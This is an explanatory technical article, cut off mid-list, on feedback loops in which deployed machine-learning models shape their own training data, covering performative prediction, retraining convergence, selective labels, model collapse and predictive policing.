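# Hidden feedback loops: how deployed machine-learning models reshape their own training data

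## How a deployed model comes to train on its own effects

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer has fitted to past examples. Organisations use such models to decide which loan applicants to accept, which patients to watch and which machines to repair. Acting on the predictions changes some of the events that an organisation's databases later record, and engineers then fit the next version of the model to those databases. A feedback loop here is a causal path from a model's output, through the world, to the data that engineers next use to train or test the model.

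Standard fitting methods assume that the data come from a source that behaves the same way whatever the model predicts. This is nearly true of weather, since a forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains. It is much less true of product recommendations or medical diagnosis. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, describes feedback loops as common in these areas. Performative prediction is the research term for predictions that change the distribution of the data they are about.

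### Once round the cycle

Suppose a water company runs 2,000 pumps and uses a model to estimate each pump's chance of failing within the next 30 days. The model's inputs, called features, are measurements such as vibration, motor temperature and hours since the last service. Every Monday the model scores each pump, and the maintenance planner sends technicians to the fifty with the highest scores. The technicians open all fifty, replace bearings or tighten seals in some, and find nothing wrong with the others.

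Meanwhile the sensors keep logging, and operators enter every breakdown in a fault register. Thirty days after each Monday, a script combines the sensor data with the register. It takes each pump's features as they stood on that Monday and adds a label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict: "failed within 30 days" or "did not fail". Four times a year the engineers retrain the model, which means they fit it again on newly collected rows and put the new version into use. The following Monday the planner gets a list from the new version, and the cycle starts again.

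Suppose a pump has a worn bearing. Its vibration is high, so the model gives it a high score, and a technician replaces the bearing. The pump runs without trouble for the next 30 days, so the script writes a row with high vibration and the label "did not fail". The row is correct, but the pump kept running because the score led to the repair. A model trained on enough rows like this will underestimate the failure risk of high-vibration pumps that nobody repairs.

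The script joins only the sensor log and the fault register, while the technician's visit is recorded in a separate work-order system. The engineers therefore cannot tell from the resulting table whether a technician rescued a pump or the pump was never in danger.

Nobody at the company designed this loop, although vendors of industrial AI also use "feedback loop" for something they offer as a feature. C3 AI's glossary entry *Feedback Loop* describes comparing a model's output with the final decision, such as whether to perform work, and retraining on the result. But the planner's decision depends partly on the score. If the planner nearly always follows the list, the comparison will mostly show agreement, however good or bad the list is. Microsoft (2019) warned developers about a closely related problem. A model wrongly suppresses a popular action in a piece of software, users stop choosing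 it because the software no longer offers it prominently, and the lack of use then counts in the next round of training as evidence that suppressing it was right.

### Direct and hidden loops

Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers at Google. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described maintenance problems they had met while running live systems. "Technical debt" is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work a team faces later when it writes software in a hurry. The Google engineers wrote that feedback loops create "analysis debt", the difficulty of predicting before release how a model will behave when it updates over time and influences its own behaviour. Their evidence is professional experience, and the passage on loops gives illustrative examples but no measurements.

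Sculley and colleagues called a loop direct when a model influences the selection of its own future training data. Microsoft's suppressed action is one example. The pump company would have a direct loop too if its engineers trained only on pumps that technicians had opened. Sculley and colleagues thought direct loops were hard to analyse but at least posed a statistical problem that researchers would find natural to work on. In theory the right tools are bandit algorithms, which choose actions partly to learn from the results. But they wrote that these algorithms do not necessarily scale to the number of possible actions in real systems, and that teams commonly use ordinary supervised learning instead, sometimes with a little randomisation to reduce the loop's effect.

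They reserved the term "hidden" for a harder case, in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. In one of their examples, one system selects products for a web page and another selects related reviews. If engineers improve the product system, visitors start clicking more or less on the reviews. This shifts the review system's training data even though nobody has changed that system. Its next version then picks different reviews, which in turn affect the clicks on products. Their other example is two investment companies that each use their own model to predict the stock market and need not share code or a database. An improvement or a bug in one company's model changes what that company bids and buys, which can change what the other bids and buys.

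Inside a single company, such loops can start with "undeclared consumers" of a model's predictions. One team writes the predictions to a log, and another team, short of time, uses the log as an input without telling anyone. The idea goes back to a 2014 workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, *Machine Learning*. A 2016 blog summary, also titled *Machine Learning*, quotes the paper's example of a news site with a model that predicts how often readers will click on a headline. A separate module that chooses font sizes begins to use those predictions. Larger headlines attract more clicks, so the predictions go up, and over time every headline on the site could grow.

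Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014), considered it hopeless to list these routes in advance for large industrial systems in which networks of classifiers feed into one another. They defined feedback without reference to the route, as the difference between the predictions a model makes now and those it would have made now if it had never published any. Their example, which they call a caricature, is a search engine that features results with a high "newsy" score. Featuring a result brings it more clicks, and the click rate is one of the inputs to the score. In the simplest version of their analysis, the model's weights stay fixed, so feedback can continue even after a team stops retraining. If the team later retrains the model, it will train on the altered click rates that have accumulated in the meantime.

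On timing, Sculley and colleagues have just one sentence. All these loops, they wrote, are harder to detect and address when they occur gradually, as may happen when a team updates its models infrequently. They do not spell out why, but analysis debt suggests a reason. The team can see what the loop does only after release, and a slow loop puts a long gap between cause and effect. At the pump company the first version with rescued pumps in its data arrives about three months after launch, and it differs only slightly from its predecessor. By then the summer has come, the company has bought new pumps and somebody has recalibrated the sensors, and any of these could explain the difference. A model that refits every hour might show a runaway pattern within a day, while its engineers still remember what they changed. (There is some compensation in a slow schedule: the loop goes round fewer times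 a year, so the damage should build up slowly as well.)

Even a diligent operator may be unable to update a model often. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives the example of a large social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

Of the two terms from 2015, "direct" and "hidden", neither clearly fits the rescued pump. The loop is not hidden in the Google engineers' sense, because no second system is involved. It is not clearly direct either, because the model has changed the pump's label, but the script writes a row for that pump whether or not a technician visits.

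Later writers extended the vocabulary to cases like this one. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, described "unintended feedback loops" between one clinical model and its own future data, which arise when clinicians change their decisions in response to imperfect predictions. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated a single service that shows buyers and sellers of houses the same price estimate and then retrains on the prices they settle on. Khritankov distinguished hidden loops by how hard they are for people to observe, because their effects are not immediate, may not appear in testing, and often lie in internal parameters that are hard to interpret. By 2024, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine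 Learning*, were using the phrase in connection with any system whose input data may depend in part on its earlier predictions. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a loop that runs through the internet, with model outputs starting to replace human annotations in the material that developers collect for training.

The wider sense of "hidden feedback loop" is more useful. It means a loop that nobody designed and that the data pipeline does not record. A loop like the one between the two investment companies, in which two separately built systems influence each other's data through the world, can be called a "cross-system loop". A loop can be hidden without being cross-system, or the reverse. The pump loop is hidden but involves only one system, while a loop between two teams' systems is not hidden if the teams know about each other and log every interaction.

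### Where the decision gets back into the data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies the loops more finely. It draws on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of interconnected systems that change over time, and represents automated decision-making as a chain. A person comes up for a decision and has true characteristics, measured features and, eventually, an outcome. A model turns the features into a prediction, and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision. That decision can feed back into almost any link of the chain, and each type of loop is named after the link it affects.

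| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | At the pump company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who or what comes up for a decision next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that understands them poorly, and later recordings come from native speakers | The company sells off pumps that score high month after month |
| Individual | The true characteristics of the case | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions | A technician replaces a worn bearing |
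| Feature | The measured characteristics | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score goes up | Any visit resets "hours since last service", even if the technician does nothing |
| Model | Which pairs of features and labels enter the training data | A hiring algorithm gets data on the skills only of candidates who got the job | Only pumps that technicians open receive a finding of "cracked" or "sound" |
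| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely | Operators run a high-scoring pump at half load for a month |

The five types covered every example in the 24 papers the researchers reviewed. The researchers don't claim the list is complete beyond that, and Fybish and Susnjak still use it. The types often occur together. Lending can involve all five at once, and a single visit to a pump can easily set off two or three.

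Individual and feature loops are the hardest to tell apart. According to Pagan and colleagues, many researchers assume that a decision changes people's real qualifications when they mean only that it changes the measurements of them. The difference matters most when people respond strategically, as students do when they drill for an admissions test without becoming any better prepared for college. A pump cannot respond strategically, but a site manager who wants a technician sooner can report more noise than there is.

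By this classification, there is no model loop if a pair of features and label joins the data set whatever the decision was. The data set grows and the model changes with it, but the decision doesn't affect which rows are added. This is a good test, but it doesn't rule out effects on what the rows contain. The pump company passes because its script writes a row for all 2,000 pumps every week, yet every repair still affects the data in those rows.

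Pagan and colleagues also simulated each type of loop on a recommendation platform with 1,000 users in two groups. Under the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and the less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89. Part of that decline came from the assumption that newcomers were more likely to join whichever group was already larger. Under the feature loop, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest, but the error faded as new clicks came in. So a loop can improve a data set as well as damage it, at least in a simulation where the new measurements are accurate.

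For anyone who has to work out what is wrong with a particular data set, the five types come down to three questions:

- Does the model change which cases the organisation records? Sampling and model loops do this.
- Does it change what happens to those cases? Individual and outcome loops do.
- Does it change how the organisation measures them? Feature loops do.

Pagan and colleagues group outcome loops with feature loops because both distort a measurable proxy for an underlying quality, such as a borrower's ability to repay. This grouping makes sense when the concern is fairness to the borrower. For repairing data, it seems better to separate them, because a real default is a different problem from one that a clerk entered by mistake.

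The answers can depend on how the script handles unopened pumps. Suppose a technician can see a crack only by opening the pump. If the script leaves unopened pumps out of the table, the model has changed which cases the company records. If the script enters them as "no crack", the model has changed how the company measures them, and some of those entries may be false.

### Positive and negative feedback, and drift

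A positive feedback loop amplifies a change, and a negative one dampens it. The pump company could have either, depending on its label. If the label is "failed within 30 days", the feedback is negative, because technicians repair high-scoring pumps, those pumps fail less often, and the next version of the model gives similar pumps lower scores. If the engineers switch the label to "technician found a fault" and count unopened pumps as fault-free, the feedback becomes positive, even with the same technicians and pumps. Technicians find faults only in the pumps they open, so the kinds of pump they visit more often collect more recorded faults, score higher and get still more visits.

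"Positive" and "negative" here describe whether a loop amplifies or dampens a change, not whether its effects are good or bad. Some authors use "negative" for loops with bad consequences. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that applies it to the way prison reduces people's access to finance and so raises reoffending, but that loop amplifies, which makes it positive in the sense used here. Veprikov and colleagues use "positive" more narrowly, for the case in which users follow the predictions so closely that the model's measured errors shrink towards zero. Positive feedback can level off when something in the system saturates, and negative feedback can overshoot and oscillate, so the direction of a loop doesn't determine whether the system settles.

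An engineer is likely to see concept drift first. Khritankov defines it as an observable change over time in the distribution of the input data. Fybish and Susnjak define it more broadly, as any change over time in the process that generates the data. Their definition suits feedback loops better because it includes the labels. They distinguish exogenous drift, which comes from the rest of the world, as when a hot summer strains the motors, from endogenous drift, which comes from the use of the model.

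Drift from either source can affect the features alone or the relation between features and outcome. If the company replaces its high-scoring pumps with new ones, the fleet gets younger, but a given level of vibration may still indicate the same risk of failure. If technicians repair the high-scoring pumps, fewer failures follow the same level of vibration. Khritankov notes that methods for handling drift usually treat it as unexpected, something to detect and then adapt to. Engineers have good reason to expect drift from a feedback loop, but they may still be unable to observe it.

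## What repeated retraining converges to

Engineers usually respond to drift by retraining. This works well when the drift comes from outside the system, because the new data reflect the new conditions. When the model itself causes the drift, each new version changes the data again. Successive versions may converge, oscillate or diverge, and even if they converge, the resulting model may be bad.

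*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem the mathematical form that most later work uses. Its results come from proofs and a simulation that combines real credit records with a formula for how loan applicants react to a scoring model.

### Stable models and good models

θ is the list of numbers that specify a model, such as the weights it gives to vibration and motor temperature. The distribution map, D, gives for each θ the distribution of features and outcomes, D(θ), that an organisation will observe after deploying that model. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) would be the same for every θ. Perdomo and colleagues let D(θ) vary with θ but assume that D stays fixed over time, so the same model would produce the same distribution whether the organisation deployed it this year or next.

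Repeated risk minimisation is an idealised form of retraining. An organisation deploys a model, collects unlimited data, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data (the loss is a measure of error) and deploys that one instead. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θₜ),

where ℓ is the loss and Z is a case with its outcome. A model is performatively stable, or a stable point, if this procedure returns it unchanged. It is already the best model for the data that it brings about. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss of all models when each one faces the data that it brings about itself. That average is called the performative risk. To test for stability, one holds the data fixed and varies the model. To test for optimality, one has to let the data vary along with the model.

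Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. To put numbers into their formulas, suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, because that forecast makes the true chance 75%. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 83%. It is too high, since it raises the true chance only to about 77%, yet its expected squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable forecast. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and this reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds. "Optimal" here means minimizing the forecaster's loss function, which can happen at other people's expense. For example, a lender whose interest rates push doubtful borrowers into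 certain default also has outcomes that are easy to predict.

Retraining is certain to reach a stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here, if two models differ by one unit, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε units. The larger γ is, the more sharply the loss curves around its lowest point and the more firmly the data determine the best model. β limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss. The condition requires the data to react only weakly to the model, but it allows a stronger reaction when γ is larger. If it holds, there is exactly one stable point, and each retraining multiplies the model's distance from that point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

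The proof also needs the loss to be smooth and strongly curved. If any of these assumptions fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never settles. In one of their examples, adapted here to the pump company, a pump is certain to fail unless a technician repairs it, and the planner sends a technician whenever the predicted probability of failure is at least one half. The model predicts 1, the technician comes and the pump survives. The engineers retrain on that outcome, so the next version predicts 0, nobody comes and the pump fails. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever because each version fits the previous round's data perfectly but is completely wrong about the round in which it is used.

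The problem arises at a threshold, where a tiny change in the prediction reverses the outcome. A planner who visits only the fifty highest-scoring pumps creates such a threshold for every pump, although the total effect may be smoother across a large and varied fleet.

Even when retraining converges, the result can be as bad as possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example. With simple values for its constants, the loss is ½θ² − θz, where θ is the model's parameter and the outcome is z = 0.75θ. Retraining treats z as fixed and picks the θ that best fits the latest data, which is θ = z. Each round therefore multiplies θ by 0.75, and θ shrinks towards 0. But because z responds to the model, the true loss is −0.25θ². If θ starts at 1, each retraining makes the deployed model worse, as the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and on towards 0, the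 highest value it can take.

This loss function is artificial. Perdomo and colleagues had also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the feedback is weak enough, which may be the case for many practical systems. Miller and colleagues replied that the bound on this distance is often too loose to rule anything out. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas would hold up elsewhere.

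*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives a practical reason to study stable points. An engineer can check whether a deployed model is stable using only the data from its deployment, by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To check whether the model is optimal, the engineer would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. Stable points also matter because retraining tends to lead to them, whether or not anyone wants it to.

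### A version small enough to work by hand

The condition above covers weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong, and does so with equations simple enough to follow on paper. A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predicted watch times more prominently. The average outcome for a given video is

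αf* + βh.

The stable signal f* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, α is the signal's strength, and h is the deployed prediction. The feedback coefficient β is the amount by which the average outcome rises when the prediction rises by one. This β is unrelated to the one in the convergence condition above. Outcomes move in the same direction as the predictions if β is positive, as in a self-fulfilling prophecy, and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

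To retrain, the platform chooses the prediction f that minimises the average of (f − Y)² + δf², where Y is the observed watch time. The term δf² is a regularisation penalty, which pulls predictions towards zero. Engineers normally add such a penalty to keep a model from fitting noise. For one video with average outcome m, the quantity to minimise is (f − m)² + δf², plus a constant. Its slope is 2(f − m) + 2δf, and this is zero when f = m/(1 + δ). While version t is in use, m equals αf* + βfₜ, so the next version is

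fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

A stable prediction has the same f on both sides of this equation, which gives f = αf*/(1 + δ − β). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that value by β/(1 + δ), so the versions converge only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With no penalty, β has to lie between −1 and 1, which for squared error agrees with the condition Perdomo and colleagues found.

The table follows four cases with α = 1, f* = 1 and a first prediction of 1.

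| β | δ | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.84 | 2.14 | 2.38 | 3.33 |

With β = 0.5, the model settles at 2, and the average outcome is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With β = −0.5, the model and the average outcome both settle at 0.67. In both cases the final model is right on average and a monitor would show no error, but the average outcome would have been 1 without the model's influence. This difference matters if someone uses the prediction to decide whether to stop acting on it. Suppose 6% of a type of pump would fail if nobody used the model. With β = −0.5, the model would settle at 4%, and 4% would fail. A manager who took 4% as the risk of leaving those pumps alone would underestimate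 that risk by a third.

With β = 1.2 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. A penalty of exactly 0.2 isn't enough, since each version would still exceed the previous one by 0.83. Any larger penalty makes the predictions converge, but to the wrong values. With δ = 0.5, the model settles on 3.33 while the average outcome is 5. Hardt accepts this error because it doesn't change the ranking. If every video has the same α and β, each settled prediction is the same multiple of that video's f*, so the best video still comes first. A platform that needs only the ranking can also rescale its predictions after every retraining, which works for positive feedback of any strength.

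In one of Hardt's examples, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the model's display ranking and only 10% on the quality of the item. Repeated retraining still converges to quality, because with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 the limit is exactly f*. But the error shrinks by only a tenth per round, so reducing it to a tenth of its initial size takes 22 rounds. A platform that retrains every night would reach that point in about three weeks, while one that retrains four times a year would need five and a half years, longer than most models or machines stay in service unchanged.

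The ranking can also be wrong when feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose one video has f* = 1 and a feedback coefficient of 0.2, and another has f* = 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.6, perhaps because its viewers rely more on the front page. With α = 1 and no penalty, the first settles at 1.25 and the second at 2, so the worse video permanently ranks higher. Hardt considers coefficients that vary between cases and notes that the result need not align with the stable signal. This seems a serious qualification for real platforms, where feedback would be equal for every item only by coincidence.

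The analysis also assumes that the platform observes outcomes for every type of case. The model may change how often a type appears, but may not remove it from the data. People must respond in proportion to the prediction, without thresholds, although some curved responses also work if the loss function matches them. They must react to the current version of the model, not to their memory of earlier ones. Finally, each version must be trained on unlimited data and be flexible enough to fit any pattern.

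The theory has moved closer to practice on flexibility since 2020. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) made the distribution map depend on a model's predictions, as in Hardt's equations, instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks better, because two networks with very different parameters can make nearly the same predictions.

Convergence is harder to guarantee with limited data. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples allows feedback only half as strong as before, and the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements per case. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a company that trains a model on a sample of users and then releases it to everyone. In the worst case, the sample reacts in ways that confirm the predictions, while the wider population reacts in ways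 that make them wrong. They applied their worst-case bounds to German employment records, where job centres use risk predictions to assign training. The more job seekers a centre assigns to training because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee that the model will also work for everyone else. The study did not measure what happened when an agency retrained its model.

### Simulated house prices

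Khritankov simulated a loop of this kind in a house-price service, using a finite data set and ordinary software. The service trained its first model on part of the oldest 30% of a well-known set of Boston house prices. The remaining houses then came up for sale one at a time. With probability p, called usage, the buyer and seller followed the model's estimate. Otherwise the house sold at its original price. When they followed the estimate, the simulation drew the sale price at random around it (on a logarithmic scale), with a variance of s times the model's current squared error. Khritankov calls s adherence, and a small s means that people follow the estimate closely. Each sale replaced the oldest one in the data, and the service retrained after a fixed number of sales, 20 in the main examples.

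When most people followed the estimate closely, the model's R² on held-out sales, which is the share of the variation in prices that the model accounts for, rose towards 1, a perfect fit. This happened without the model learning anything new about houses, because the held-out sales came from the same market as the training sales, and prices there had moved towards the estimates. A simple linear model started with a lower score than a more flexible one built from decision trees but overtook it after several rounds, presumably because prices that follow a linear formula are easy for a linear model to fit. When fewer than half of the users followed the estimate, the score sometimes stalled or fell, because the random variation in their prices added noise.

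If a share p of buyers follows the estimate on average and the rest pay the original price, then α = 1 − p and β = p in Hardt's equations, and the limit is f*, the original price level. On these assumptions, the loop leaves average prices unchanged in the long run and mainly reduces the scatter around the estimates. But if p = 1, the update becomes fₜ₊₁ = fₜ, and every model is stable. A first version that overvalues houses by 20% would then keep doing so forever, with buyers paying 20% too much and the service measuring hardly any error.

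Veprikov and colleagues later developed a more general theory, which treats each round of use and retraining as an operation that transforms the probability distribution of errors. They prove that, under a condition on how this distribution scales, the errors concentrate at zero if the scale factor grows and spread out without limit if it shrinks.

If everybody uses the model and their prices scatter around its estimate with s times the old squared error, the new squared error is roughly s times the old one. In simulations by Veprikov and colleagues, the errors vanished at s = 0 and kept growing at s = 3. With only 10% usage and s = 0.9, they stayed about the same. When only some people use the model, those who ignore it should keep the errors from vanishing entirely, so it seems safer to read the simulations as showing whether errors shrink or grow than where they end up. Veprikov and colleagues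 tested only linear models on two synthetic data sets, and neither they nor Khritankov used records of how real buyers respond to an estimate.

### When the world drifts as well

All of this assumes that the world outside the loop stands still. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both sources of drift. At round t, the data are a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

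D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model, Pₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ is Pₜ's share of the data in round t. The convergence condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α (not Hardt's α) is the smallest αₜ in any round. If at least half of the data always come from outside, the feedback can be twice as strong as before without destabilising the retraining.

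Data that the model cannot influence help stabilize its predictions. In the runaway sequence above, if β = 1.2 with no penalty and half of the data come from an outside source that stays at 1, the average outcome is 0.5 × (1 + 1.2h) + 0.5 × 1 = 1 + 0.6h. The predictions then settle at 2.5 instead of growing forever.

But if the outside part changes, the stable point moves with it, and retraining is always one step behind. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from this lag is at most proportional to the distance the stable point travels, plus a constant for the starting error. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well when the world changes slowly and badly when it changes quickly and unpredictably. Seasonal change falls in between. Hardt shows that if the outside part repeats in a cycle and the feedback is weak enough, the models settle into a repeating cycle. At the pump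 company, the summer and winter models might differ every year even when nothing is wrong, and an engineer could easily mistake this for the oscillation that negative feedback produces.

### Language models that train on model-written text

Text from one language model is published on the web and becomes training data for the next. This feedback loop is unusually short, and researchers can run it in the laboratory with real models, so they can test the theory better here than with house prices.

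In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto studied what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on data that it has partly labelled itself. They started with examples labelled by humans. In every round they added a fixed number of new human-labelled examples and a fixed number labelled by the current model, kept all the old data, and retrained. A set of photographs of hospital workers illustrates their central idea. Two thirds of the workers are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing visible separates the two. A model that always gives the most probable answer labels every new photograph "nurse", so the share of nurses in the data rises. A model that picks labels at random in the original proportions makes more mistakes but keeps the share at two thirds.

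"Data Feedback Loops: Model-driven Amplification of Dataset Biases" proves that, for methods that roughly preserve the proportions in their training data, the total bias never exceeds the bias that one round of training can add, multiplied by the ratio of all new examples to new human examples. The multiplier is 2 if half of the new examples come from the model, and 5 if 80% do.

The experiments gave mixed results:

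- In an image-classification task where half of the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds with 80% model labels. Accuracy improved over the same period, because the data set grew tenfold.
- In a task of describing what people in photographs were doing, women made up 70% of the subjects for a selected group of activities. The first model already predicted 90%. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with 80% model labels, and 95% with half.
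- With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the method of generating text made the difference. When the model picked words at random from among the likely ones, the average number of quotation marks per text, a crude sign of repetition, went from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable text (a method called beam search), the number went from 2.5 to 5.7. Human texts had 0.1.

The same beam-search loop reduced the share of toxic text from about 14.5% to 11.5%, further below the 23% in the human data. By the researchers' definition, this move away from the data is also amplified bias, although most people would welcome it.

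In the best-known result on such loops, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models degrade when each generation trains on text produced by the one before. The rarer parts of the original distribution disappear first. For example, suppose a phrase occurs in one text out of a thousand, and each generation produces a thousand texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A model trained only on those texts cannot recover it, and over many generations more and more phrases are lost.

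This is an obvious worry for medical text, where rare findings are often the important ones. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes training GPT-2 on medical reports and then, for several generations, on its own synthetic reports. The researchers extended the protocol to Qwen3-8B, which is about 65 times as large. As in the 2024 loop, synthetic data replaced the originals, so the experiment tests an extreme case.

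*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) questioned the assumption that synthetic data replaces real data, since developers rarely throw away their old data. When the researchers added synthetic data to the real data instead, collapse no longer occurred.

Hardt's equations help explain why. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. With unlimited data, each retraining multiplies the model's distance from human text by λ. Even with 90% synthetic text, the distance shrinks by a tenth per round. The distance still approaches zero if the human share declines slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but not if it declines as fast as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

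If λ = 1, the model in these equations stays the same rather than collapsing, because with unlimited data no phrase is ever lost by chance. So the equations explain why human text stabilises the loop, but collapse must come from things they leave out, such as limited samples and imperfect fitting.

When developers keep all their training data, the current model matches the whole pool, so adding more of its own text leaves the proportions in the pool unchanged on average. Sampling errors also matter less as the pool grows, because each new batch is a smaller part of it. But recovery from old mistakes is slow. If a fifth of the additions are human text, the total number of rounds must eventually grow 32-fold to halve an initial error. If the model trains only on the latest batch, with the same share of human text, halving the error takes about three rounds.

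Keeping the old data does not fully solve the problem, though. Taori and Hashimoto kept all of theirs and added human examples every round, but the beam-search model still became more repetitive. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* always generated text with some randomness in its experiments and left deterministic generation and human filtering for later work. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the generated text resembles a fair sample of the training data. People who choose which outputs to publish also skew the sample, in a direction that depends on their taste.

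*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures model-written text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as raw material for training data. From a sample of 5.1 million pages, and after correcting for detector errors, it estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It was 33% for pages entirely in English, about 12% on the most widely linked sites and 6% on US government and university domains.

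As a rough estimate, a 25% share of model text gives a multiplier of 1.33 in the bound from *Data Feedback Loops*, so feedback would add at most a third to the bias from a single round of training. That is much milder than in the laboratory loops with 80% or 100% model text, and it is consistent with the lack of any obvious collapse so far. But the 25% figure counts pages rather than words, and developers filter pages and weight some sources more than others. The bound also assumes that human text stays the same, which becomes doubtful once people edit with language models or pick up their style.

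Filters can't be relied on to keep generated text out of training data, either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages, into FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl. It found one such page there, which a language filter had rated as English with a confidence of 0.985. The crawl contained 34 maze pages, so finding one is consistent with the study's reconstruction of the filtering process, which lets through 3% of them. A simple statistical word generator produced the nonsense, not a language model, so the page is evidence about the filters but not an instance of the loop itself. Fluent text from a modern model would presumably pass more easily. Neither study trained a model on the text it counted, so researchers still have to use the equations and the small experiments to infer how today's mixture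 will affect the next generation of models.

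## Labels that exist only where the model acted

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so a model that affects who gets a loan also affects which labels the bank will have when it next retrains. Most of the theory of retraining assumes instead that an organisation eventually sees the outcome of every kind of case, whatever its model predicted.

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this situation in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective if an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the fully automated version. A model computes a score from each applicant's features, and the organisation accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold. The organisation has every applicant's features but observes labels only for the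 people it accepts.

| Use | Label | Which cases have one | Mistake that usually leaves no record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending | Repaid or defaulted | Applicants who got a loan | Refusing someone who would have repaid |
| Card payments | Genuine or fraudulent | Payments the system let through | Blocking a genuine payment |
| Bail | Came to court or did not | Defendants who went free before trial | Detaining someone who would have come |
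| Recommendations | Clicked or ignored | Items the platform showed | Leaving out an item the user would have liked |
| Policing | Offence recorded | Mostly places where police patrol or residents report | Missing an offence elsewhere |

Several decisions can combine to remove a label. In the bail case described in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a judge may set an amount, the defendant pays it or doesn't, and anyone who stays in jail cannot miss a court date. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the test that settles the diagnosis (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

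Labels missing at random cause less trouble than labels missing because of a model's predictions. If a failed disk destroys a random 5% of a bank's repayment records, the bank has fewer records, but the rest still resemble its borrowers. When the bank uses a model to refuse loans, the missing labels are concentrated among the applicants the model predicted were least likely to repay. Selective labels also differ from outcomes that an action changes. If a repair prevents a pump from failing, the pump still gets a label, but a refused applicant has none.

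### An urn with two districts

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the process to a model simple enough for proofs. A precinct has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds red balls for past incidents in A and black balls for past incidents in B. Every day goes like this:

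1. Somebody draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer finds an offence with a probability equal to that district's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the ball goes back with a new ball of the same colour. If not, only the old ball goes back.

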